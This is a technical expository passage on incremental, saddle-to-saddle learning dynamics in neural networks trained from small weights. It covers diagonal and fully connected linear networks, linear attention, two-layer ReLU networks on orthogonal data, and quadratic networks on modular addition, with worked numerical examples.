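The scores also carry information from one plateau to the next. Suppose one dormant coefficient has a score of 0.9 and a current gradient of 0.05, while another has a score of 0.2 and a gradient of 0.1. The first needs 2 more units of accelerated time and the second needs 8, so the coefficient with the smaller gradient activates first. Pesme and Flammarion point out that always following the steepest direction out of a saddle would give orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard greedy method for sparse regression. That method does not always reach the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

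The order is much simpler if the inputs have roughly equal variances and are nearly uncorrelated, and the target has only a few nonzero coefficients of clearly different sizes. Pesme and Flammarion showed that the network then learns the coefficients one at a time, from largest to smallest, at accelerated times close to 1/|βᵢ|, and none switches off. With other data, several coefficients can activate or switch off at once.

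### A coefficient that switches off and returns with the opposite sign

Pesme and Flammarion illustrate their algorithm with two correlated inputs and true coefficients of −0.2 and 2. Their printed data matrix has a negative entry where a sum of squares should be. The calculations below use 0.1 instead, which reproduces the saddles they list. With this change, the average square is 0.5 for the first input and 0.05 for the second, and the average product of the two inputs is 0.1.

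The first input has a negative true coefficient, but it tends to be large when the second input, which has a large positive coefficient, is large. Both inputs therefore correlate positively with the target, and their gradients at the start are 0.1 and 0.08.

| Accelerated time | β₁ | β₂ | Loss | Scores at the end of the plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | 1 and 0.8 |
| 10 to 13.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 and 1 |
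| 13.3 to 46.7 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.006 | −1 and 1 |
| After 46.7 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 | |

The first coefficient activates at time 10 with the wrong sign, because the first input serves as a proxy for the second. By then the second coefficient has a score of 0.8. Its score has to rise by another 0.2 before it activates, and at a rate of 0.06 this takes 3.3 units of time, which is the length of the next plateau. If its score had started from zero, the plateau would have lasted 16.7 units.

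At time 13.3 both scores equal 1, so neither coefficient can be negative. This rules out a direct jump to the true solution. Instead, the first coefficient becomes 0 and the second becomes 1.6, which is the best solution the constraints allow.

The first input now correlates negatively with the residual, and its score falls from 1 to −1 over 33.3 units of time. The score passes through zero at time 30, when the neuron has shrunk to its starting length. The neuron then grows again with the opposite sign. Kunin and colleagues ran a simulation modelled on this example and saw the same sequence, with the accumulated utility reaching zero before the coefficient returned.

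### Fully connected linear networks

A fully connected linear network computes f(x) = AWx, where the matrix W contains the input weights and A the output weights. Replacing W with MW and A with AM⁻¹, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the function unchanged. For example, two neurons that each carry one singular mode can be replaced by two that each carry a mixture of both. The critical points therefore form continuous families, and it makes little sense to ask which neuron has learned a given mode.

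Kunin and colleagues avoid this problem by applying AGF to the singular value decomposition of the product AW. This splits the network's map into orthogonal pieces, each pairing one input direction with one output direction. The decomposition is unique if the singular values are distinct. The pieces play the role of neurons, but because they must stay orthogonal, they no longer evolve independently.

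Let M be the matrix of average products between the residual's components and the inputs. The total utility of the dormant pieces is largest when they align with the singular vectors of M, and a piece with singular value σ then has utility σ/2. The piece with the largest singular value activates first.

The k active pieces then minimise the loss among all linear maps of rank k. This is a classical problem called reduced-rank regression. Let C be the matrix of average products between outputs and inputs, and let Σ be the input covariance. The solution projects the ordinary least-squares map CΣ⁻¹ onto the top k eigenvectors of CΣ⁻¹Cᵀ, and the remaining loss is half the sum of the other eigenvalues. Each round therefore raises the rank by one and removes one output direction from the residual.

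When Σ commutes with CᵀC, as it does when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, learning one mode leaves the singular values and vectors of the others unchanged. Mode k so accumulates utility at the constant rate σₖ from the start of training and activates at accelerated time 1/σₖ. Kunin and colleagues report that Gidel, Bach and Lacoste-Julien derived the same times and loss levels for gradient flow in 2019, so AGF and gradient flow have the same limit in this case.

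Martin and colleagues found the same timing for uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. In their setup, one layer starts at zero and the other consists of small random weights with orthonormal columns. As the numbers of inputs, outputs and neurons grow in proportion, the separate steps merge into a continuous process that learns the strongest modes first.

When the matrices do not commute, learning one mode changes the singular values and vectors of those that remain. Kunin and colleagues' Conjecture 4.1 gives a formula for this case, assuming that the dormant pieces keep their ranking from one round to the next. Under this formula, if the next piece has accumulated utility S and its new singular value is σ, it activates after a further time (1 − S)/σ. A standard theorem shows that the old and new singular values alternate when listed in order, but it does not cover the singular vectors, on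 which the alignment depends. Cost minimisation also ranks the modes by a different matrix, so the two rankings can differ when the inputs have unequal variances.

The evidence for the conjecture is experimental. Kunin and colleagues trained networks on random linear targets, using Gaussian inputs whose variances followed a power law. The formula predicted the growth of the singular values well whether or not the matrices commuted. Martin and colleagues' analysis does not settle the conjecture, because it covers uncorrelated inputs with equal variances, for which the matrices always commute.

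### Greedy low-rank learning

In *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020), Li, Luo and Lyu had already described the rule that AGF gives for fully connected networks. They studied a symmetric matrix W = UUᵀ trained on a convex loss, a setting that includes filling in the missing entries of a matrix. Their algorithm, greedy low-rank learning, starts from the zero matrix. It adds a tiny column to U in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, trains until U stops changing, and repeats until it reaches the global minimum.

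Li and colleagues proved that gradient flow follows the first phase of this algorithm as the initial weights shrink to zero, provided that one direction out of the origin is strictly better than all others. For later phases, they also had to assume that when the flow nears each saddle, the fraction of its remaining deviation that lies along the best direction out does not shrink to zero. In experiments, they recovered a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from 30% of its entries. Gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely as the initial weights got smaller.

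The alignment assumption can fail in a diagonal network. Dormant coefficients with different scores differ in size by a power of α. As α shrinks, the coefficient with the best current gradient can become negligible compared with one that has a higher score, so the greedy rule can pick the wrong coefficient. Greedy low-rank learning keeps no such scores because each phase starts with a fresh column.

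The two kinds of network also converge to different kinds of solution. For matrices, the natural counterpart of the sum of absolute coefficients is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient flow from vanishing weights would minimise it. Li and colleagues found a counterexample in a 4 × 4 matrix with six known entries, each equal to either 1 or a large number R. When R = 100, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank two and norm 400, but gradient flow converges to a rank-one solution with norm 20,002. In this example, training from small weights favours low rank over a small nuclear norm.

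### Linear attention

The last linear example is a simplified transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. Its attention heads combine information from different positions in a sequence, and it is called linear because it omits the usual softmax function. Kunin and colleagues took the setup from a 2025 analysis by Zhang and colleagues. Each sequence contains N examples, each an input xₙ with a label yₙ generated by a random linear rule, followed by a new input x′ whose label the network must predict. The rule changes with each sequence, so the network has to infer it from the examples.

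Each head has a key vector K, a query vector Q and a single number V. It adds the following term to the prediction:

V × (Q · x′) × the sum over n of yₙ(K · xₙ)

If K and Q both point along a direction v, the head measures how the labels vary along v in the examples and applies the result to the new input. The head's output is a product of three weights, so κ = 3 and the head behaves like a neuron.

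The utility of a head at the start is NV QᵀΣ²K. The input covariance Σ is squared because it enters once through the examples and once through the new input. The utility is largest when K and Q align with the first principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. After the network has learned that component, its term drops out of Σ², and the remaining heads align with the next component. The maximum utility in round k is Nλₖ²/(3√3), where λₖ is the k-th largest eigenvalue of Σ.

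Kunin and colleagues also showed that heads aligned with different components do not interfere with each other during cost minimisation. Learning component k lowers the loss by

½Nλₖ² / (T + (N + 1)λₖ)

where T is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Take two components with eigenvalues 2 and 1 and sequences of ten examples. The loss starts at 1.5, falls to 0.7 after the first component and to about 0.34 after the second. It does not reach zero because this model cannot recover the rule exactly from a finite number of examples. As N grows, the drop for each component approaches λₖ/2.

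If μ is the length of the longest dormant head at the previous jump, the wait for component k is at least √3/(Nλₖ²μ) in ordinary time. For a given μ, halving the eigenvalue λₖ quadruples this bound. The formulas recover those of Zhang and colleagues. Kunin and colleagues use simulations to support the match between AGF and gradient flow in this model, but they do not prove it.

The predicted order also depends on the heads' random starting weights. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) approximates the growth of a key vector's weight k along a component with eigenvalue λ by dk/dt = λ²k². Starting from k₀, this weight becomes large at about time 1/(λ²k₀). If the eigenvalues are 2 and 1, a head that starts with more than four times as much weight along the second component as along the first would therefore learn the second component first. As in the earlier race between two neurons with κ = 3,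 shrinking all the initial weights by the same factor does not remove this possibility, though having many heads should make it less likely.

Whether the heads learn one after another also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* finds that they learn at the same time when gradient flow is replaced with spectral gradient descent, an idealised version of the Muon optimiser that gives every singular direction of a weight update the same size. In the paper's approximation, the weights along all components then grow at the same constant rate and stop at λ^(−1/3). With eigenvalues of 2 and 1 and very small starting weights, the first component takes about 0.8 times as long as the second. Under gradient flow from equal starting weights, the first would take a quarter as long as the second.

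## ReLU networks: what is proved and what is not

The proof for diagonal linear networks relies on a closed equation that ReLU networks generally lack. A ReLU neuron also responds to only some of the data points, and that set can change as the neuron's weights change direction. In May 2026, Town and colleagues nonetheless proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained from vanishingly small weights learns in discrete steps, which a short algorithm predicts from the data and the starting weights. Their proof requires orthogonal inputs. For other data, most rigorous results concern the first plateau, and in several examples the network never fits its training data.

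### Why orthogonal inputs simplify the problem

Town and colleagues consider n training points whose inputs are orthogonal unit vectors, which requires at least n input dimensions. Each point has a nonzero label yᵢ, and the loss is half the mean squared error. Every input weight vector starts with length α in a random direction, and every output weight starts at α or −α with equal probability. Gradient flow keeps the absolute value of each neuron's output weight equal to the length of its input weight vector, so the output weight never changes sign.

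A neuron responds to point i when w · xᵢ is positive. With orthogonal inputs, gradient flow gives

d(w · xᵢ)/dt = (1/n) a rᵢ if the neuron responds to point i, and 0 otherwise

where rᵢ is the residual at that point. With correlated inputs, the right-hand side would also contain a term for every other point to which the neuron responds. Here, if w · xᵢ starts negative, it never changes, and the neuron never comes to respond to that point.

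If a neuron responds to a point whose label has the opposite sign to its output weight, w · xᵢ shrinks to zero, and in the limit of small α this takes no accelerated time. Town and colleagues assume that w · xᵢ then stays at zero, as it does in standard software, which sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to zero. From then on, each neuron responds only to points whose labels have the same sign as its output weight, so the neurons with positive output weights train independently of those with negative ones.

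### Growth rate and loss drop

Take a dormant neuron with a positive output weight. Let Y be the square root of the sum of the squared labels of the unfitted points to which it responds. During a plateau, the residual at each of these points equals its label, so the components of w grow in proportion to the labels. The vector w turns toward the sum of yᵢxᵢ over these points, which has length Y. Once w points in that direction, its length obeys

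d|w|/dt = (Y/n) a = (Y/n) |w|

because a and |w| are equal. The neuron therefore grows exponentially at rate Y/n, which is 1/n times the root of the summed squared labels. AGF gives the same rate, since the neuron's maximum utility is Y/(2n) and κ = 2.

After the neuron activates, it grows until its output equals the label at each of these points. This happens when aw is the sum of yᵢxᵢ, so the final squared length |w|² is Y. The loss falls by Y²/(2n), which is all that these points contributed to it before activation.

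A neuron with a larger Y grows faster and also lowers the loss further. If all dormant neurons started each plateau at the same length, the network would always take the largest available drop next. But they keep the lengths they reached on earlier plateaus. Town and colleagues track these lengths with the exponent described earlier, ln |w| divided by ln(1/α), which climbs from −1 to 0 at rate Y/n in accelerated time. Their Algorithm 1 repeats four steps:

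1. Compute Y/n for every dormant neuron from the points that are still unfitted.
2. Find the neuron whose exponent will reach 0 first at these rates, and record the time.
3. Raise the exponents of the other dormant neurons by their rates times the elapsed time.
4. Give the newly active neuron the weights that fit its points, and mark those points as fitted.

The algorithm stops when no dormant neuron responds to an unfitted point. Its only inputs are the labels, the signs of the output weights and a list of which neurons respond to which points at the start, so it predicts the whole run without training the network. It has the same structure as AGF, but its cost minimisation step changes only the newly active neuron, because the others already fit their points.

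### Four points and three neurons

This example applies Algorithm 1 by hand to an invented data set, and its numbers do not appear in the paper. The data set has four orthonormal inputs with labels 9, 4, 2 and 4. The network has three neurons, D, E and F, all with positive output weights, and its loss starts at 14.625.

| Neuron | Responds to points | Initial growth rate | Activation time | Loss drop | Loss afterward |
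|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 and 2 | 2.46 | 0.41 | 12.125 | 2.5 |
| D | 1 and 3 | 2.30 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 2 |
| F | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |

For neuron E, Y is the square root of 81 + 16, or about 9.85. Its growth rate is a quarter of that, about 2.46, so it activates at time 1/2.46. Neuron D grows almost as fast at first because it also responds to point 1, which has by far the largest label. By the time E activates, D's exponent has risen from −1 to −0.064.

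E's activation fits point 1, so only point 3 still drives D's growth. D's growth rate falls from 2.30 to 0.5, but its exponent needs to rise only another 0.064 for D to activate, which takes 0.13 units of time. By then F is growing twice as fast as D, and its activation will lower the loss four times as much. D still activates before F because it keeps the growth it gained from point 1 before E fitted that point. If D had returned to its starting length when E activated, D would have activated at time 2.41, long after F.

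Such a short plateau is visible only if the starting weights are extremely small. When E activates, D's length is about α^0.064, which is 0.64 for α = 0.001. With that α, the two neurons would fit point 1 partly together, and Algorithm 1 would no longer describe the training accurately. D is shorter than 0.01 when E activates only if α is below about 10⁻³¹.

### The convergence theorem

The main theorem of Town and colleagues states that, as α goes to zero, the weights in accelerated time converge to the path that Algorithm 1 constructs. As in the theorem for diagonal linear networks, the convergence is uniform between jumps. The theorem requires four conditions, where a neuron matches a point if it responds to it at the start and its output weight has the same sign as the label:

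- every point has at least one matching neuron
- every neuron matches at least one point
- no two neurons match exactly the same points
- no two neurons tie for the next activation

A random neuron matches a given point with probability 1/4, so all m neurons miss it with probability (3/4)^m. This falls so quickly that a width of order log n is enough to cover every point. The third condition sets an upper limit on the width, because two neurons in a very large network are likely to match the same points. Town and colleagues therefore require m to be well below 2^(n/2). For 64 points, half of them with positive labels, their bound implies that 31 neurons meet the first three conditions with at least 99% probability. The fourth condition then fails only for exceptional sets of labels.

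The proof divides each transition from one saddle to the next into slow growth, rapid fitting and realignment. The fitting phase is hard to analyze because any error at points already fitted can turn the new neuron toward them, which can increase the error. Town and colleagues bound the error and the turning together, first until the neuron reaches a small fixed length and then until it reaches its final length. The theorem gives no explicit value of α that is small enough for a particular data set.

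Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion had already proved a case of incremental learning, or learning in separate steps, for ReLU networks in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss* (2022), although Town and colleagues call their 2026 theorem the first rigorous proof. The earlier case has two drops in the loss and is also for orthogonal inputs. It assumes that one neuron matches every point with a positive label and another matches every point with a negative label. The network then fits all the labels of one sign in one drop and the rest in the other, and the two groups train independently. The 2026 theorem also covers networks that need several neurons for each sign, where one neuron's activation can slow the growth of others, as in the four-point example.

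### Six neurons on 64 points

To test the algorithm, Town and colleagues trained six neurons on 64 orthonormal points with gradient descent. They used the absolute values of standard Gaussian draws as labels and gave every neuron a positive output weight, so that the loss curve would show only one of the two independent processes. The weights started at a scale of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. To avoid numerical problems, they stored a rescaled copy of the weights and tracked the logarithm of the scale separately.

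The loss dropped sharply at the times Algorithm 1 predicted, and the network fitted a new group of points at each drop. On a logarithmic scale, the neurons' lengths followed straight lines, which became less steep when another neuron fitted some of the same points.

The time of the first drop also agrees with the growth formula. The drop came after about 507,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or 5,070 units of time. To grow from e⁻⁵⁰⁰ to about one in that time, a neuron must grow at a rate of 0.099, which corresponds to squared labels that sum to about 40. Each neuron responds to about half of the points, so the expected sum is 32, and 40 is plausible for the fastest of six neurons.

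Six neurons are barely enough for this data set. Each has an even chance of responding to a given point, so on average one of the 64 points would activate no neuron. In the reported run, every point must have activated at least one, because the loss fell below 10⁻²⁰. The experiment supports the algorithm close to the limit that the theorem describes, but it does not test starting weights of ordinary size.

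### Width and the norm of the solution

Many different networks can fit the same points. Researchers often compare them by their squared norm, the sum of all squared weights, and regard a smaller norm as a sign of a simpler solution. For orthogonal data, half of the smallest possible squared norm is

√(sum of squared positive labels) + √(sum of squared negative labels)

Two neurons achieve this minimum, one for each sign. In 2022, Boursier and colleagues proved that gradient flow converges to such a solution as α goes to zero, if the starting weights include the two neurons their theorem assumes. Meeting this condition with random weights can require a very wide network. With 32 positive and 32 negative labels, a random neuron matches all the positive ones with probability 2⁻³³, so a network would need more than eight billion neurons to have one such neuron on average. Boursier and colleagues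 expected narrower networks to still fit the data but pass through more saddles and end with a larger norm.

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, proved that narrower networks, with on the order of log n neurons, are enough for the loss to converge to zero with high probability. This holds for any initialization scale, as long as each output weight starts at least as large as the corresponding input weight vector. The inputs can be weakly correlated, and random inputs meet the condition on correlations with high probability if the dimension is at least of order n². The result does not determine the norm of the solution.

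The norm is almost never minimal at such widths. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025), in *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization*, studied orthogonal data with weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm. They showed that a solution with the smallest penalised loss requires the same two neurons as in the 2022 theorem, and that the network must contain them at the start. Gradient flow reaches such a solution with probability at most m × 2^(−k), where k is the number of points with the more common label sign. For 1,000 neurons and 32 points of each sign, this is less than one in four million. Without weight decay, the same bound applies to the share of activation regions that contain a minimum-norm fit. Boursier and colleagues left open how far from the minimum a narrower network would end up.

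We can answer this question with Algorithm 1, because each active neuron contributes its final Y to half the squared norm. In the four-point example, the three neurons contribute 9.85, 2 and 4, for a total of 15.85. A single neuron that fitted all four points would contribute only 10.82. Dividing the labels among several neurons increases the norm because a sum of square roots is larger than the square root of the sum.

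The increase is limited because few neurons do most of the fitting. Each new neuron fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign, so after about log n activations nearly all the points are fitted. If there are N positive labels, all equal to 1, and every neuron fits exactly half of those left, the contributions are √(N/2), √(N/4) and so on. They add up to about 2.4√N, compared with a minimum of √N. Town and colleagues proved that, with high probability, half the squared norm is at most

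5(√n₊ + √n₋) × the largest absolute label

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. If the labels have similar sizes, the squared norm therefore grows as √n and is within a constant factor of the minimum. If a few labels are much larger than the rest, the minimum can be far smaller than this bound, and the theorem no longer guarantees a constant factor.

The theorem also restricts the width. It requires log m to be much smaller than k^(1/8)/log k, where k is now the smaller of n₊ and n₋, and this quantity is still below 1 when k is a hundred million. For data sets of ordinary size, the evidence comes from experiments. When Town and colleagues increased the width in proportion to log n, the squared norm grew with the minimum, staying a roughly constant factor above it. In another experiment, they kept the data set at 32 points and increased the number of neurons. The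 norm approached the minimum when the starting weights were small, but kept rising with PyTorch's much larger default initialization.

The theorem does not explain why the norm falls as networks trained from small weights get wider. Its proof bounds the norm for every choice of the first log n neurons and does not use the order in which they activate. A sharper result would have to account for how each activation depends on earlier ones.

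### Early alignment with general data

When the inputs are not orthogonal, a neuron can keep turning while it grows, and the inputs that activate it can change. The 2022 analysis by Boursier and colleagues covers nonzero inner products between inputs only if they are about as small as the starting weights. They regard the problem with larger inner products as no easier than the general case.

The first plateau is much better understood. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, gave a quantitative version of the clustering that Maennel and colleagues described informally in 2018. Their analysis uses a neuron's activation pattern, the set of data points to which it responds. Near the origin, the pattern determines a target vector, which for the squared loss is the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the points in the pattern, divided by the total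 number of data points. All neurons with the same pattern and the same sign of output weight turn toward the same direction. If that direction has the same pattern, they can settle there. Otherwise they cross into a region with another pattern and turn toward a different target.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that almost every neuron either settles near one of these stable directions or stops responding to any of the data. If the starting weights are small enough, this takes an arbitrarily small fraction of the plateau. How small they must be depends on the data but not on the number of neurons, so the result also holds for infinitely wide networks. The theorem does not cover neurons that start almost exactly opposite their target, and it assumes that the function measuring alignment has no saddle points on the sphere. This assumption always holds for two-dimensional inputs but can fail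 for more complicated data.

The number of stable directions depends on the data. With n orthogonal inputs, it is of order 2ⁿ, so neurons can remain spread over many directions after the first plateau. With many samples in a fixed dimension, the number can be very small. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, showed that the stable directions then concentrate around those of the full data distribution. For a linear target and symmetrically distributed inputs, the full distribution has only two stable directions. They conjectured that any small teacher network also gives only a few stable directions.

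Neurons also grow at different rates in different stable directions. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied this for classification with a slightly smoothed ReLU. They proved that neurons that reach the best directions outgrow all the others, which become negligible by comparison as the starting weights shrink. The network then behaves like one with a single neuron for each of the best directions, however many neurons it started with. In AGF, these directions have the highest utility, so the result confirms for this setting that utility determines which neurons activate first when κ = 2. Their general theorems cover training only until the weights reach ordinary size. For XOR-like data, they analyzed later training under an assumption they tested experimentally, and found that the neurons became more strongly clustered.

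### When alignment prevents a fit

Early alignment can leave a network without the neurons it needs later. In *Early Alignment*, Boursier and Flammarion give an example in which the neurons have a bias and the data are three points in a V shape, with inputs close to −1, 0 and 1 and labels close to 1, 0 and 1. Two ReLU neurons can fit these points exactly, but gradient flow from small weights converges to the least-squares line, and the loss stays above zero however many neurons the network has.

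This happens because the neurons with positive output weights have only one stable direction, in which they respond to all three points. They grow together and act as a single linear neuron. In the limiting case with inputs exactly −1, 0 and 1 and labels 1, 0 and 1, the least-squares line is flat at 2/3, and the residuals are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. A positive neuron that responded only to the right-hand point would still lower the loss, but no such neuron is left. The negative neurons cannot lower the loss, because a ReLU neuron that responds to the middle point also responds to at least one end point, and its output there cancels or outweighs any gain in the middle.

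Earlier theorems guaranteed that infinitely wide networks fit their data, but they assumed a smooth activation or infinitely many data points. For AGF, the example means that what the network can learn next depends on the remaining neurons as well as the residual. The network can learn a useful feature of the target only if some dormant neuron can still turn toward that feature.

Failing to fit the training data can be an advantage when the labels are noisy. In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold*, Boursier and Flammarion proved that, for a noisy linear target in d dimensions and at least on the order of d³ log d samples, a network of any width converges to a nearly linear function close to the ordinary least squares solution. The proof makes restrictive assumptions about the inputs and starting weights, but experiments with 10,000 neurons and Gaussian inputs in five dimensions gave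 similar results. With fewer than about 3,000 samples, the network fitted the noise and had a much larger test error than least squares. With more samples, it no longer fitted the noise, and its test error came close to the noise level.

Correlated data can also separate two kinds of simplicity, few neuron directions and small norm, which coincide in very wide networks trained on orthogonal data. Boursier and colleagues (2025) constructed data sets whose labels come from a single linear rule, but for which the smallest-norm fit needs neurons in two directions. They proved that, starting from small enough weights and with sufficiently weak weight decay, the network almost always ends up equivalent to a single neuron. Similarly, in the matrix example, gradient flow favoured low rank over a small nuclear norm.

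### Neuron Pursuit

No known counterpart of Algorithm 1 provably predicts every later saddle for general data. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, by Kumar and Haupt, proves a result about individual saddles and uses the conjectured sequence of saddles to design a training method. The paper covers deep networks whose activation is ReLU or a similar function, raised to a power p.

The theoretical part concerns saddles at which some hidden neurons have all their incoming and outgoing weights equal to zero. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, the network stays near it for a long time. Meanwhile, the weights of those neurons remain small but converge in direction, much as they do near the origin. The squared length of each such neuron's incoming weights also becomes p times that of its outgoing weights. In a two-layer network, this is the ratio at which the conserved quantity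 D from AGF is zero.

The proof is harder near the saddle than near the origin because the network's output no longer scales as a simple power of all the small weights. Kumar and Haupt overcame this by showing that, close to the saddle, the output splits into a part that does scale this way and a part that does not depend on the small weights. They did not prove what happens after the network leaves the saddle. In their experiments, it approached another saddle of the same kind, and the neurons whose weights had become zero near the first saddle stayed at zero until the network reached the second.

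The Neuron Pursuit algorithm builds a network by imitating this sequence. It starts with one neuron in each layer, using specially chosen weights, and trains the network with gradient descent. It then repeatedly adds a neuron, choosing its layer and its incoming and outgoing weights, and trains the enlarged network. Kumar and Haupt report that networks built this way learned successfully in numerical experiments. These results support greedy construction as a training method, but they do not establish that an ordinary network, which starts at full size, would learn the same features in the same order.

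The four-point example shows how a greedy method and ordinary training could differ. A greedy method that searched every direction for the neuron with the highest utility would choose one that responds to all four points, fit them in a single drop in the loss, and reach the minimum norm. Ordinary training needs three drops because none of its three neurons responds to all four points. The second drop also depends on neuron D's growth before the first.

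## Modular addition and group composition: learning one frequency at a time

Kunin and colleagues' main nonlinear example is a quadratic network trained on modular addition. Every neuron in a quadratic network responds to every input, so the analysis avoids the activation patterns that complicate ReLU networks. The network learns one Fourier frequency with each drop in the loss, and the encoding of the numbers largely determines which frequency it learns next. Marchetti and colleagues later extended the analysis to every finite group and to sequences of more than two elements.

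### The task and its Fourier transform

In modular addition, sums wrap around to zero at a fixed number p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 20, for example, 15 + 9 = 4. The task became a standard test case in mechanistic interpretability after researchers found that trained networks represent the numbers with Fourier features and add them by rotating around a circle.

Kunin and colleagues start with a fixed vector x of p entries and subtract the mean, so the entries sum to zero. They encode each number a as x(a), which is x shifted cyclically by a places. The network receives x(a) and x(b) and must output x(a + b). It trains on all p² pairs with the squared loss.

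The discrete Fourier transform writes x as a sum of cosine waves. For odd p, entry c of the vector is

x[c] = the sum over j of (2|Xⱼ|/p) cos(2πjc/p + sⱼ)

where the frequency j runs from 1 to (p − 1)/2. The magnitude |Xⱼ| measures how strongly frequency j is present in x, and sⱼ is its phase. Shifting x by a places changes each phase by an amount proportional to a and leaves the magnitudes alone. Adding two numbers therefore amounts to adding phases, separately at each frequency.

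Each neuron has an input vector u for the first number, an input vector v for the second, and an output vector w. It computes

(u · x(a) + v · x(b))² w

As in other quadratic networks, κ = 3.

### Why a neuron turns toward a single frequency

Squaring the sum gives three terms. The term (u · x(a))² depends only on a. If a is fixed and b varies, the target x(a + b) runs through every shift of x, and these shifts average to zero. This term is therefore uncorrelated with the target, and so is (v · x(b))². The utility comes entirely from the cross term, 2(u · x(a))(v · x(b)).

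Let uⱼ, vⱼ and wⱼ be the Fourier coefficients of the three weight vectors. The utility of a dormant neuron at the start of training is then

U = (4/p³) × the sum over j of |Xⱼ|³ |uⱼ| |vⱼ| |wⱼ| cos(δⱼ)

where δⱼ is the phase of uⱼ plus that of vⱼ, minus that of wⱼ, minus sⱼ. The magnitude |Xⱼ| appears cubed because x enters once through each input and once through the target. No term mixes two frequencies.

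Suppose a neuron devotes a share qⱼ of its squared length to frequency j. Its best contribution from that frequency has matching phases and an equal split among u, v and w. This contribution is Mⱼqⱼ^(3/2), where

Mⱼ = √(2/(27p³)) |Xⱼ|³

Because the exponent is greater than one, a neuron has less utility when its weights are divided among frequencies. A neuron split equally between two equally strong frequencies has 71% of the utility of a neuron that uses one of them. Utility is therefore highest when all the weight is on the strongest frequency. Theorem 5.1 of the AGF paper states that, at this maximum, u, v and w are cosines of the strongest frequency with matching phases.

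The theorem also states that the utility has no other local maxima, so almost every neuron would turn toward the strongest frequency. A short calculation contradicts this claim. If a neuron is fully aligned with a weaker frequency and a small amount ε of its weights moves to the strongest one, the gain is proportional to ε³, because all three coefficients of the new frequency are small, but the loss is proportional to ε². The utility therefore falls for small ε, so every frequency present in x gives a local maximum.

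The strongest frequency still has a large advantage. If the three coefficients of frequency j have the same size z and matching phases, z grows at a rate proportional to |Xⱼ|³z². The time it needs to become large is inversely proportional to the product of |Xⱼ|³ and its starting value. Within one neuron, a frequency with half the magnitude of another can therefore become dominant only if its coefficients start about eight times as large. Neurons that settle on a weaker frequency have a lower utility, so they usually activate later. The predicted order thus depends on competition among both neurons and frequencies, and in most cases the cube of the magnitude strongly favors the stronger frequency.

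### How several neurons learn one frequency

For a neuron aligned with a single frequency, u · x(a) and v · x(b) are cosines of two angles, A and B, that depend on a and b respectively. If they have equal amplitudes, their squared sum is proportional to

(cos A + cos B)² = 1 + ½cos 2A + ½cos 2B + cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

Only cos(A + B) depends on a + b. The other terms add errors that depend on 2a, 2b or a − b, or on neither a nor b, and these errors limit how much of the neuron is worth adding. By the earlier formula U²/(2Q), this neuron can lower the loss by at most |Xⱼ|²/(9p).

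Several neurons with different phases can cancel the errors. By Theorem 5.2, a group of neurons aligned with frequency j can lower the loss by at most |Xⱼ|²/p, nine times as much as one neuron can, and any group of six or more can reach this limit.

For an even number N of neurons, the construction sets the two input phases of neuron i to add up to i × 360°/N, and alternates their difference between 0° and 180° from one neuron to the next. Each neuron's output phase matches the sum of its input phases, after a correction for the phase of x. With six neurons, the sums are 60° apart, the unwanted terms cancel, and the useful ones reinforce each other. With four neurons, the same pattern does not cancel the terms in 2a and 2b. The theorem does not rule out a different arrangement that works with fewer than six neurons.

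Once the group has reached the limit, its output equals the frequency-j part of x(a + b). The residual no longer contains that frequency, so the formula for the utility of the remaining dormant neurons is the same as before but without the term for j. The next group therefore learns the strongest remaining frequency. Cosines of different frequencies are orthogonal, so the loss splits into one part per frequency, and the new group does not disturb the old one. A network with 3p neurons has at least six neurons per frequency.

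This argument simplifies AGF by assuming that all the neurons in a group activate together. If the first neuron reached a minimum on its own, it would produce only a ninth of the drop, and its errors would become part of the residual for the next neuron.

The argument also requires active neurons to stay aligned with their frequency j while they adjust. Kunin and colleagues give a proof that the gradient has no component along any other frequency, but they appear to overlook frequency 3j. The product of a wave of frequency j and one of frequency 3j contains a wave of frequency 2j, which correlates with the unwanted term in 2a. If x contains frequency 3j, the gradient can therefore move the group's neurons toward it until the group has cancelled that term.

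### The experiment with three frequencies

Kunin and colleagues tested the prediction with p = 20 and a vector x made of three cosine waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and amplitudes 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The corresponding Fourier magnitudes are 10, 5 and 2.5. The loss starts at 6.5625, and the formulas give the following values.

| Frequency | Magnitude | Maximal utility | Earliest activation | Loss drop | Loss afterward |
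|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 0.11 | 5 | 1.5625 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 1.25 | 0.3125 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 7.0 | 0.3125 | 0 |

The activation times are lower bounds, in accelerated time, for a neuron that starts with length α and grows only through the given frequency. A neuron that has already grown on an earlier plateau can activate sooner.

Halving the magnitude divides the loss drop by four but the utility by eight, so the plateaus lengthen faster than the drops shrink. By these bounds, the plateau before the network learns frequency 5 takes up almost nine-tenths of training, although this frequency accounts for less than 5% of the initial loss.

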